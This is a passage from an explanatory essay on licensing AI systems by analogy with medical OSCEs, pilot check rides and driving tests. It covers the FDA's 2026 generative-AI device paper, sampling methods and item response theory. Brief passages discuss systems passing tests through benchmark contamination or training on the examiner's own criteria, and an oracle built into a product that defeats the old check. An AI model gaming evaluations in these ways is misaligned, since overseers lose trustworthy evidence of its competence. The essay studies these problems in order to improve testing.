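Some real examinations do better than the first row. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* covers 93 medical students in Saudi Arabia who took a ten-station OSCE with a reliability of 0.85. Working backwards through the formula gives a reliability of about 0.36 for one station, so eight stations would be enough to reach 0.8. Case specificity varies in degree, so examiners have to measure it for their own cases and candidates.

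Organisers have good reasons to want fewer cases, because each one needs a room, an examiner and often an actor. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, used the theory to study a cut from 12 cases to 8 in South Korea, with data from 439 students. As a rough estimate from the formula, an examination with a reliability of 0.70 on 12 cases would have a reliability of about 0.61 on 8.

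The theory can also divide the error into its sources. *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors*, a Heidelberg study, separated the influence of the student, the station and the examiner. This helps organisers decide where to spend their money. Suppose that 6 of the 9 units of error in the example come from how well a case suits the candidate and 3 from the examiner. Ten cases with one examiner each then give a reliability of 0.53. Adding a second examiner to every case raises it to 0.57, but assigning the same twenty examiners to twenty different cases, one each, raises it to 0.69. New cases help more because they test the candidate in other situations, while a second examiner only makes the judgement of the same performance more accurate.

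The simple formula is for ranking candidates who all take the same cases. A hard case lowers everyone's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Difficulty does matter when candidates have to reach a fixed pass mark, because easy cases help weak candidates pass. The Heidelberg researchers therefore estimated both a *generalizability* coefficient, for comparing candidates, and a *dependability* coefficient, which also counts differences in difficulty as error.

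Reliability also depends on who takes the examination. If twenty excellent doctors sit an OSCE, they may differ so little that its reliability is close to zero, even though each of them would treat nearly every patient properly. The coefficient measures how well the examination distinguishes between candidates. Someone approving a single AI system needs to know how often that system will fail, which the coefficient does not show.

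### Agreement between examiners

Airlines that use evidence-based training must show that their instructors grade alike, which regulators call *concordance*. The UK CAA requires airlines to measure it and to include every instructor in a standardisation programme, and EASA has published guidance on how to do this. The requirement to measure concordance suggests that regulators do not take it for granted, but does not show that concordance is high.

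The form of marking can also change which students do well. At each station in the Saudi examination, physicians filled in a checklist and gave an overall rating. The two scores shared 85% of their variation at one history-taking station, but as little as 35% for physical examination. A student can get full marks on a checklist by asking every listed question without listening to the answers. An overall rating lets the examiner penalise that but leaves more room for personal taste, so neither is clearly the right standard for judgement.

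### Do the results predict later work?

An examination can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also compare its results with performance elsewhere. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations Provide Valid Clinical Skills Assessment in Emergency Medicine* compared 239 medical students' marks in a five-station OSCE with their evaluations from emergency department shifts. The correlation was 0.40, so the two measures shared 16% of their variation.

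The true relationship may be stronger, because unreliable scores weaken a correlation. If both measures had a reliability of 0.6, a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.6, and an observed 0.40 would correspond to about 0.67. But the study on communication skills found no significant correlation between OSCE scores and ratings from supervised practice, although the practice ratings did correlate with each other. The study's interpretation is that the OSCE measures knowledge of communication skills and the practice ratings measure their application. Doctors may also behave differently when they know that an examiner is watching.

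Most of this research compares one assessment with another. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of measurement properties*, which covers OSCEs in physiotherapy, includes four studies of whether the examinations measure what they should. One compared OSCE scores with course marks, one with another examination and one with performance in supervised practice. The fourth checked whether practising physiotherapists scored differently from students. None of the four compared scores with patients' health.

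Such evidence is harder to collect, because patients' outcomes take years to appear and depend on many things besides the doctor. A Canadian team led by Robyn Tamblyn followed 3,424 doctors for up to twelve years after they took a national clinical skills examination. The team reported in 2007 that doctors who scored lower on communication later had more complaints that medical regulators considered justified. This is some of the better evidence that a few hours of sampled cases can predict behaviour years later, although complaints are an imperfect measure of care quality.

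*Recertification* requires qualified doctors to pass assessments again at intervals. Specialists certified by the American Board of Internal Medicine before 1990 are certified for life, but those certified from 1990 onwards must recertify. In 2014, Bradley Gray and his colleagues compared doctors certified just before the change with others certified just after it, and found no significant difference in hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. Costs grew slightly less for the patients of doctors who had to recertify.

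This comparison tests whether requiring doctors to recertify improves care. A doctor's score could predict how well she treats patients even if being re-examined does not make her better. There is moderate evidence that scores predict how well doctors treat patients, and weaker evidence that repeating examinations improves patients' health.

### What examiners rely on besides the sample

A few hours in a simulator once or twice a year are only part of the reason passengers trust a pilot. The pilots in Landman's experiment had flown for an average of 12 years and almost 7,000 hours. Applicants for a European airline transport pilot licence must be at least 21 and have 1,500 hours of flying experience. A pilot who has done all the flight training for a new aircraft type in a simulator then flies real routes in a stage that EASA calls "line flying under supervision". Doctors likewise spend years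 in medical school and in supervised posts. Their supervisors see many more decisions than any examiner does, including those a doctor makes when she is tired or has forgotten that anyone is watching.

Training records also help an examiner interpret a result. If a pilot with a good record makes an odd mistake in a check, the examiner can treat it as a lapse and test the point again. The same mistake is much more worrying if the pilot's instructors have repeatedly noted it. Age is a cruder guide, but a minimum age excludes candidates who have had little time to gain experience.

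Human candidates also share abilities and motives that examiners do not need to test. An examiner assumes that a doctor who recognises a description of a heart attack will still recognise it if the patient misspells "chest", and that a pilot wants to survive the flight. Examiners can therefore use their few cases to test points on which qualified people are known to differ. Examiners who test AI systems in the same way cannot make these assumptions, since a language model may handle a difficult case well and fail when the same case is reworded in a way no doctor would notice.

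A yearly check works only if people change slowly. *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014), another study involving Casner, found that pilots who relied on automation kept their instrument scanning and aircraft control reasonably well. The thinking skills needed for manual flying were more at risk, and keeping them may depend on how actively pilots follow what the automation is doing. EASA's guidance on lapsed ratings likewise calls for more refresher training the longer a pilot has gone without using the rating. These rules are based on gradual decline, whereas an update can abruptly change how an AI system makes decisions.

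## Should AI systems be licensed as people are?

A licence is permission from an authority to do certain work under stated conditions. Tate and colleagues give the example of a driver's licence, which covers some vehicles and not others. The authority grants it on several kinds of evidence, such as the applicant's age, a driving course, a road test and any earlier record. The authority claims only that it has enough assurance for the purpose, not that the driver will never crash. Engineers, doctors and regulators have proposed approving AI systems similarly, though they differ in how much of human licensing they want to copy.

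### Licences for military systems

Tate and colleagues propose *evidence-based licensure*, in which an authority would license an autonomous system for specified missions in specified environments. The licence would often cover a team of people and machines, because the result depends on how well they work together. For each property that matters, such as safety or security, developers would write a *dependability case*, made up of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. For example, the claim that a drone will not hit obstacles might rest on a narrower claim that it can detect buildings in flight.

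Tate and colleagues score behaviour with what they call a *normative oracle*, which combines an answer key, a grader and a score. It can be a program or a panel of experts, and it doesn't need to be given the best decision in advance. For example, choosing a good path across rough ground is hard, but anyone can see afterwards that a vehicle got stuck. Scoring by outcome works less well for the clinics' assistant. If it tells the man with the tight chest to wait until Tuesday and he is fine on Tuesday, the decision may still have been bad, because another man with the same symptoms could have had a heart attack.

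Developers sometimes build an oracle into the product. Suppose the clinics' examiners use a program that flags dangerous classifications, and the supplier adds it to the assistant, which then corrects itself before replying. The examiners then need a new check, because the old one is part of what they are testing. Tate and colleagues describe such a case on the Boeing 787. Developers put a check for misaligned transponder data into the routine that handled such data. They set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

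A reconnaissance drone's first licence can cover only light wind and flat country, if that is useful enough to justify putting it into service. Records of those flights would then count as evidence for a wider licence. The system would need a new licence after learning or an upgrade. Examiners could retest it on a schedule, after particular events, or both. If the results supported only a narrower licence than before, the operators might be able to restore the original version. The system could also be recalled if monitoring showed that its decisions had moved away from the oracle's standard.

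Every time developers change the system, they must therefore make the change work and then argue for the licence again. Tate and colleagues wanted a theory of how to combine evidence about parts of a system, so that developers would not have to redo the whole argument, but they did not have one. They found little practical help even in the safety literature, which was the most advanced. They concluded that the methods available in 2016 were not sufficient for fielding systems that learn.

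### Check rides and driving tests

Mark Roboff argued more directly for assessing AI systems as pilots are assessed in *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an opinion piece in Aviation Week from about 2020. He chaired an international committee on standards for AI in aviation, which had found no clear way to certify neural networks under existing aerospace standards because engineers cannot read a network as they read ordinary code. Roboff points out that examiners do not attach electrodes to a pilot's head during a check ride, and would not know how to interpret the readings if they did. Regulators rely on ground school and the check ride instead. For an AI system, he compares ground school to checking whether the training data represent the real world, and the check ride to the requirements for simulators and test procedures.

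The comparison with pilots shows that people can reasonably trust a decision-maker whose workings they cannot inspect. It does not show that a check ride is enough by itself, since passengers have other reasons to trust pilots. It also understates what examiners of AI systems can do. Engineers can record every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do for the neurons in a pilot's brain, and even a partial understanding of those numbers may help engineers locate a fault.

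ILS Stuttgart's *Trusting AI Pilots?* describes an AI flight school that researchers at the University of Stuttgart have built on a commercial flight simulator. They write training scenarios, from basic manoeuvres to complex emergencies, in a machine-readable formal language. An electronic instructor demonstrates each scenario for the AI pilot to imitate. An electronic examiner then scores the AI pilot's flight for safety, stability, control inputs, economy and mission success. It tracks both the average deviation from the target values and the spread, because an aircraft that alternates between 100 feet too high and 100 feet too low has an average error of zero.

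Such measurements suit flying skill better than judgement. They can show that the AI pilot held its altitude, but not whether it should have turned back ten minutes earlier. The examiner also sends feedback to the AI pilot's learning system, so the pilot trains on the criteria it will later be tested on. A human trainee gets feedback too, but usually takes the final test with a different examiner. The Stuttgart researchers want their school to supplement established software checks, and they leave open whether it could lead to a licence.

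For automated cars, the obvious model is the driving test. Henry Liu, director of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, proposes a two-part test. In the first part, the vehicle must handle a fixed set of situations, such as another car cutting in. In the second, it drives in simulated ordinary traffic for long enough to estimate how often it crashes. In a trial that Liu's team reported in 2025, the open-source driving program Autoware passed 6 of 14 situations and crashed roughly a thousand times as often per mile as an average human driver. Human driving tests have no equivalent of the second part, because a learner would have to drive for many years before an examiner could estimate her crash rate. Sebastian Pfotenhauer, who studies innovation and society, and his colleagues discussed the idea of a driving test for automated cars in the journal Science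 Robotics in March 2026.

### Licences for clinical AI

Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing clinical AI in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025. A system would first take examinations, then work under supervision, and then receive a licence that expires after a set time. During the supervised stage at the clinics, a nurse might approve each of the assistant's classifications before the patient saw it. This would produce evidence from real messages while the nurse could still correct mistakes.

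A time limit requires a licence holder to show again that the system deserves its licence, whereas a regulator has to make a case against the system to withdraw a permanent approval. But fixed terms suit people better than software. The clinics' supplier updates the assistant monthly, so under a two-year licence it would replace the examined version after a month and issue about two dozen more before the licence expired. A time limit is therefore useful only alongside rules about updates.

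### The FDA's discussion paper

The most detailed proposal for medicine is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published on 18 August 2026. It concerns devices that use *generative AI*, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency states that it is not proposing a change of policy or telling companies what evidence to submit, and the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses.

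The FDA observes that nobody tests clinicians on every scenario they may meet (quoted in Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*), so it is considering a *competency-based approach* for devices. A company would test its device on structured cases, confirm the results in conditions close to clinical use, and keep checking after the device goes on sale. Many such devices run on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model alone.

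The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, gives the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries a lot, even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the chest pain advice less directive. The clinics' assistant would rank high on this scale because it tells patients what to do, and a mistake could be fatal and hard for patients to notice. Sending everyone to hospital would not be a safe way to pass, because the FDA also counts unnecessary escalation as harm.

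The first stage is *benchmarking*, which means running the device through a large set of standard tests without involving patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists five areas of competence, and one more for *agentic* systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. The table pairs these areas with tests that Innolitics describes and with scenarios for the invented assistant.

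| Area of competence | What a benchmark might test | A scenario for the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | A pregnant woman reports a bad headache and swollen hands |
| Analytic capability | Asking for missing facts, not settling on an answer too early, calculating doses | The man with the tight chest has not mentioned whether he is short of breath |
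| Safety behaviour | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | A patient presses the assistant to change his insulin dose, which is not its job |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, no coercive wording | A patient who reads poorly has to understand that he should leave for hospital now |
| Generalizability | The same quality across repeated runs, rewordings, dialects and levels of literacy | The message about the tight chest arrives again, misspelt and in dialect |
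| Agentic competence, where relevant | Noticing a tool's errors, asking a person before an irreversible step | The medication list fails to load, and the assistant has to notice |

*FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Hall Render, explains that the company would fix the scoring rubrics, expert adjudicators and pass criteria in advance. This prevents the company from choosing the most flattering standard after seeing the results. The adjudicators would have to be independent of the company and the foundation model's developer, even if an adjudicator is a language model. The FDA is also considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test data or run parts of the assessment.

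#### Confirming the results in clinical conditions

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in use. The gap that Basu and colleagues found between scripted and real messages is a good reason for this caution. The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, could take five forms, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. The company runs the device on records of real patient inputs, with synthetic cases added where data are scarce.
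2. In a *shadow deployment*, the device works on live cases, but nobody treating the patients sees its outputs.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device, as in an OSCE.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may assign them at random to care with or without the device.

The FDA does not expect every device to need the fifth. For a system that holds conversations, the order is also not a simple ranking. In a shadow deployment, the clinics' assistant could not ask the man with the tight chest whether he was short of breath, because he would never see the question. It would have to judge from what he told the nurse. An actor could answer, but would probably write more like a scripted patient than a real one. The clinics would therefore learn more by using both methods than by using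 either alone.

Many of a device's replies can't be checked against a single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing them with clinicians' replies. The reference could be a panel whose consensus represents the accepted standard of care, or the "median clinician in practice". These are very different standards. Suppose a panel agrees on how to classify 200 messages, and a typical nurse working alone matches the panel on 170. An assistant that matches it on 172 is slightly better than the nurse but still disagrees with the panel on 28. The assistant could also be more dangerous than the nurse if her 30 errors were mostly excessive caution and its 28 included ten missed emergencies.

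Adrienne Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that pass criteria should follow from a statement of what the device must do, and that the FDA has not discussed how to write such a statement for a device whose outputs vary. The same specification problem limits formal proof. Comparing the device with clinicians partly avoids this problem, because it sets a standard without anyone having to define a good answer in advance. Lenz also expects sample sizes to be difficult to set, and the FDA has asked for advice on how to do it. She sees little new in the two stages, which she equates with the verification and validation that device makers already carry out.

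#### Checks after approval and changes by suppliers

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A company might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for drift. Innolitics strongly favours this exchange, arguing that a study before approval tests one version at one point in time and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper approval, but its point about versions is sound.

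The exchange's weakness is that patients use the device while the missing evidence is still being collected. A new doctor also has a lot left to prove, but a senior colleague can step in before her decision affects a patient, which someone reviewing a sample of last month's messages cannot do. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered to accept such an exchange before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to do so.

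The FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate a supplier's updates to the foundation model, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible means. The maker might repeat the original benchmarks on the changed device. For some changes, it might only have to keep a record in its own quality system, but others might need the FDA's authorisation first. Alternatively, the maker might use a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets it make certain anticipated changes without a new application.

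Innolitics suggested in 2024 that a company could rerun a fixed performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. The test would reveal an update that affected its cases, but might miss one that affected only other cases. The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer of a foundation model would describe its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. The agency concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

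#### The response so far

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. It received more than 500, with conflicting advice, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all commented. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but wants the FDA to refine the scheme. It warns that poor calibration in either direction could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment.

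The legal basis is uncertain. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The analysis on Mondaq predicts that the approach would almost certainly require new legislation, whereas Lenz thinks testing before approval fits existing processes and only monitoring afterwards may need new powers.

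Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington expects the guidance to take months or years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

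There is little practice to learn from in the meantime. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics names one possible exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model to communicate with patients but follows a fixed protocol.

### The maturity that a driving test assumes

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, objects that a driving test relies on a maturity it does not measure. An examiner who watches a seventeen-year-old turn, merge and park for half an hour does not check whether he knows that a child may run after a ball, or that a police officer's signal overrides a green light. Examiners rely on the minimum age as evidence that he does. A car that passes the same test has shown the skills that examiners thought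 worth testing in people, but not this background knowledge.

A medical examination that works for doctors can measure something different in a language model. In people, knowing the answer and being able to use it tend to develop together over years of study and practice, so a good mark is evidence of both. A language model may instead do well because its training data included the questions. The FDA lists this problem, known as *contamination*, among the weaknesses of public benchmarks.

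Passing the same test can be a much less reliable sign of competence in an automated system than in a person, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 90% of learner drivers who take a test are competent, and that competent learners pass 95% of the time and incompetent ones 30%. Of 1,000 learners, 855 competent and 30 incompetent ones pass, so about 97% of those who pass are competent. Now suppose that only 30% of the automated systems that developers submit are competent, and that competent systems also pass 95% of the time, but incompetent ones pass 60% of the time because developers trained them on similar scenarios. Of 1,000 systems, 285 competent and 420 incompetent ones pass, so only about 40% of those that pass are competent.

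Koopman's objection is a convincing argument against giving machines an unchanged human test, but a much weaker one against licensing in general, because examiners can test some of what they take for granted in people. The FDA's tests of generalizability do this by rewording cases and varying the dialect. But nobody has a complete list of what human candidates share, so examiners will discover some omissions only when a system fails.

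Evidence from outside the examination can fill part of the gap. Tate and colleagues would count the developer's track record, earlier successful uses of the system's modules, and the system's operating history in similar conditions. That operating history is like a pilot's logbook, except that after an update the logged hours belong to an earlier version of the system.

### The effects of copying and replaying

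In other respects, a machine is much easier to examine than a person. A doctor may need six hours for 36 cases, while a hundred copies of the clinics' assistant could sort 3,600 messages in minutes. Examiners can therefore estimate one system's failure rate directly, whereas no human examination is long enough to do this for a single doctor. Scoring then becomes the bottleneck, since a physician who took five minutes to judge each answer would need 300 hours for all 3,600.

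Examiners can also return a machine to the same state and change one detail. Landman and colleagues could not do that with their pilots, because recovering from one stall prepares a pilot for the next. An assistant restored to its starting state retains nothing from earlier tests. The clinics could send it the message about the tight chest a hundred times with the asthma included and a hundred times with it left out, and any difference beyond chance would be due to the asthma. They could also replay a real incident on the old and new versions, if the supplier had kept the old one available.

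One examination can also cover every identical copy of an AI system, whereas each doctor has to be examined separately. But the copies share the same faults. A nurse who tends to miss early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, puts her own patients at risk, and a colleague may notice. If a thousand clinics use an assistant with the same fault, patients at all of them are at risk, and a second opinion from another clinic's copy does not help. An assistant can therefore pose a greater risk than the median nurse even if their average error rates are the same. Finding the fault is also more valuable in an assistant, because one correction can repair every copy.

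Licences also influence people because they can be lost. A pilot practises before a proficiency check partly to protect her career. An AI system has no career to protect, so a company has to face the threat of losing the licence. For the clinics' assistant, the choice of company is not obvious, because the supplier, the company that hosts the language model and the clinics that write the instructions can all change how the assistant decides. The FDA would hold the maker of the finished device responsible for showing that it is safe, which gives the maker a strong reason to demand notice of updates from the foundation model's developer.

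## How are scenarios chosen and decisions scored?

An examination that could support a licence needs a set of scenarios and a way to mark the system's decisions in them. Examiners have a lot of freedom in choosing both, and their choices can change a result more than a real difference between two systems would.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a paper on testing for dangerous cyber capabilities, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise examiners to start from the decision that the results will inform. An examiner first establishes who will decide what, then which threats matter to that decision, what concrete events those threats could involve, which abilities the events depend on, and at what level an ability becomes dangerous. If an authority worries only about insiders at power stations, for example, it doesn't need to test whether a model can research a target from outside. Experts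 should agree on the threshold while they design the test. These practitioners have not tested their advice experimentally, but the order makes sense in other fields too. The clinics have to decide whether the assistant may answer patients without a nurse's approval, so their examination needs enough emergencies to show how often the assistant misses one.

### Blueprints and random draws

A *blueprint* lists the types of situation that an examination must contain and the number of scenarios for each. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the blueprint for the driving test that Autoware failed. It has 14 competencies, such as responding to a car that cuts in or to a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk. The competencies whose counts the paper discusses in detail have between 33 and 99 test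 cases each. The 14 competencies cover the types of collision that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. The blueprint therefore leaves out the types that made up more than a third of those crashes, and a perfect result would not show whether a system can avoid them.

A blueprint for testing automated vehicles that contained only rare emergencies would miss most crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper on method, cites a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This does not mean that ordinary conditions are more dangerous per mile, because cars spend most of their time in them.

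Once they have a blueprint, examiners can use *stratified sampling*. They draw scenarios at random within each type and weight each type's result by its share of real use. For example, the clinics could sort last year's messages into four types and draw 100 from each.

| Type of message | Share of real messages | Wrong decisions in 100 | Contribution to the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
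| Prescriptions and appointments | 60% | 1 | 0.60% |
| Minor new symptoms | 30% | 4 | 1.20% |
| Possible same-day problems | 9% | 9 | 0.81% |
| Possible emergencies | 1% | 20 | 0.20% |

The estimated failure rate in real use is the sum of the last column, 2.81%. Without the weights, the clinics would have reported 34 errors in 400, or 8.5%. A random sample of 400 messages from the whole year would have included only about four possible emergencies, too few for the clinics to discover that the assistant gets one in five such messages wrong.

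Possible emergencies contribute only 0.20 of the 2.81 percentage points, so the clinics need to see each row as well as the total. The total also depends heavily on a single wrong decision about a prescription or appointment. The estimate would have been 2.2% with no such errors and 3.4% with two. The clinics also have to sort the old messages before sampling them, and an emergency that reads like a prescription query will end up in the first row.

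For their 14 competencies, Liu and his colleagues spread the test cases across a range of situations rather than drawing them at random, because they wanted to show that a car avoids collisions throughout that range. Random draws are suited to estimating a failure rate. In the cut-in test, each case is defined by the distance to the other car and the difference in speed when the other car starts to move over. Using 11,701 real cut-ins from a driving dataset, the researchers graded possible cases by how hard the automated car would have to brake. They left out trivial cases and those that would require harder braking than any human driver in the data had managed. From the remaining range they chose 36 cases, spaced more closely where the risk was higher, and ran each three times.

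Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass others with similar distances and speeds, and they calculate a confidence level from this assumption. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the confidence level describes how much of the range the cases cover, provided that the assumption holds. The assumption is a fair approximation for a car's distance and speed, but not for the wording of patients' messages.

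### Oversampling dangerous cases

The clinics drew a quarter of their sample from a type that makes up 1% of real messages, and corrected for it afterwards. *Importance sampling* is the general form of this method. Examiners choose dangerous cases more often than they occur and give each result a weight:

estimated failure rate = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) / n, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, and fᵢ is 1 if the system failed test i and 0 if it did not. The probability of scenario xᵢ is p(xᵢ) in real use and q(xᵢ) in testing.

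Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on 1 drive in 10,000, and examiners raise this to 1 in 10. They then give each drive with a cut-in a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If 100 of 1,000 test drives include a cut-in, and the only crashes are on 50 of those 100, the raw crash rate is 5%. The weighted estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 crash in 20,000 drives. A thousand drives in ordinary traffic would most likely have included no dangerous cut-ins.

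In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied this method to simulated traffic. They trained the surrounding cars to decide when to make a hostile move and which move to make, while otherwise driving as people do. Mcity explains that the training discards the long stretches when everyone behaves as expected and keeps the moments that demand action. The cars learned to choose moves that would make the estimate as precise as possible, rather than moves that would cause the most crashes.

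On a simulated two-lane highway, the automated car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 test drives, compared with about 1.6 in 10 million in simulated natural traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave similar crash rates. The researchers needed about 91,000 drives on average to get within 30% of the true rate with the trained cars, and 190 million without them. One variant of the training produced an environment that underestimated the crash rate. The researchers could recognise the error because they had also run the large natural-traffic simulation, which most examiners will not have done.

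The later Michigan framework uses the same principle. At each moment, the simulator multiplies the probability that each nearby car makes a given move by the probability that the move causes a crash. It then makes the most dangerous car more aggressive and leaves the others alone. A drive's weight is the product of the ratios for all its moments. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, reports that this estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than natural traffic does. The test also revealed faults that the researchers had not been looking for. For instance, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers fixed after the researchers reported it.

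Weighting makes the estimate correct for the simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic. Liu and colleagues adjusted how often their simulated human drivers make mistakes, such as overlooking a neighbouring car, until the crashes matched accident records. This tuning partly explains why the rate they report for those drivers, 2.93 crashes per million miles, is close to the real Michigan figure of 3.00. The match also does not show that the simulated drivers react to an automated car as real people would.

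Importance sampling also needs a probability for every scenario. A traffic model gives a probability for each move by each car, but nobody has a comparable model for the exact wording of a patient's message. The clinics can know roughly what share of messages concern possible emergencies, so they can weight scenarios by message type. Within each type, they should sample real messages instead of writing their own.

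### Searching for failures

*Adversarial search* looks for scenarios in which the system fails. The searcher tries a scenario, observes how close the system came to failing, and changes the scenario to bring it closer. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network to control the eight cars nearest to the automated car and rewarded the network only when the automated car crashed. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a setting for how hostile the other traffic is, so testers can raise the difficulty gradually.

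The share of failures in such a search depends on how effective the search is, so it can't be read as a failure rate. Suppose the clinics have a language model reword the message about the tight chest 4,000 times, and the assistant classifies 12 versions as routine. A more effective search might find 12 in the first 100 attempts, although the assistant would be no more dangerous to patients. Importance weights cannot correct for this, because the searcher's probabilities, q(x), are usually unknown and the search may never visit some situations that occur in real use. If q(x) is zero for a situation, no weight can include its failures in the estimate.

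Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, built scenarios from reconstructed Chinese accidents and reports that the search found 84% of the safety-critical ones. This percentage is not the car's failure rate or a measure of how safe it is.

A search can still justify refusing approval, since one realistic message that leads the system to put a dying patient at the back of the queue may be enough. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the searcher may have been unskilled or stopped too early. Examiners should keep the cases they find separate from the random sample. If they added them to the 100 possible emergencies, the estimate for that type would depend on how hard they had searched.

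### Choosing the next question from the last answer

Examiners who test many versions may want to use fewer scenarios each time. *Item response theory*, which large human examinations use, estimates how able a candidate is and how difficult each question, or item, is on the same scale. The common version of the theory gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

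where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply success depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty, the candidate has an even chance. With a discrimination of 2, a candidate one unit more able than the item is difficult succeeds 88% of the time, and one who is one unit less able succeeds 12% of the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) suggests that this could also reduce the effect of items with wrong answer keys, which may discriminate poorly.

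An item's information about a candidate is a²P(1 − P), so it is greatest when the candidate is equally likely to pass or fail. For the item above it is 1 at that point, 0.42 for a candidate one unit more able, and about 0.01 for one three units more able. An *adaptive test* uses this in a loop:

1. The program gives the candidate a first item, often at random.
2. It estimates the candidate's ability from all the answers so far.
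3. It picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimate is precise enough.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried adaptive testing on 38 language models, with a confidential bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from China's examination for medical undergraduates. The adaptive test used 1.3% of the questions, or about 37, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. The researchers recommend the test for screening and monitoring, but say it cannot replace clinical validation.

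Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response theory to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97–99%, as any ten items would have. With ten items, adaptive choice gave 18–34% less error than random choice, but with 50 items random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that adaptive choice saved less when a benchmark's items had similar discrimination.

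The larger difficulty for an approval is that an adaptive test estimates ability, not a failure rate. It gives each system items that the system has about an even chance of getting right, so a good system and a bad one may both fail about half of them. The mix of items also differs from the mix of situations in real use. The theory assumes that a system that handles hard cases will nearly always handle easy ones, which is a safer assumption for doctors than for language models. A *person-fit* statistic, which flags improbable patterns of right and wrong answers, can reveal exceptions, but only if the test includes the easy items that an adaptive procedure would skip. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, adds that different systems receive different sequences of items in an adaptive test, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce.

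### Do old difficulties hold for new models?

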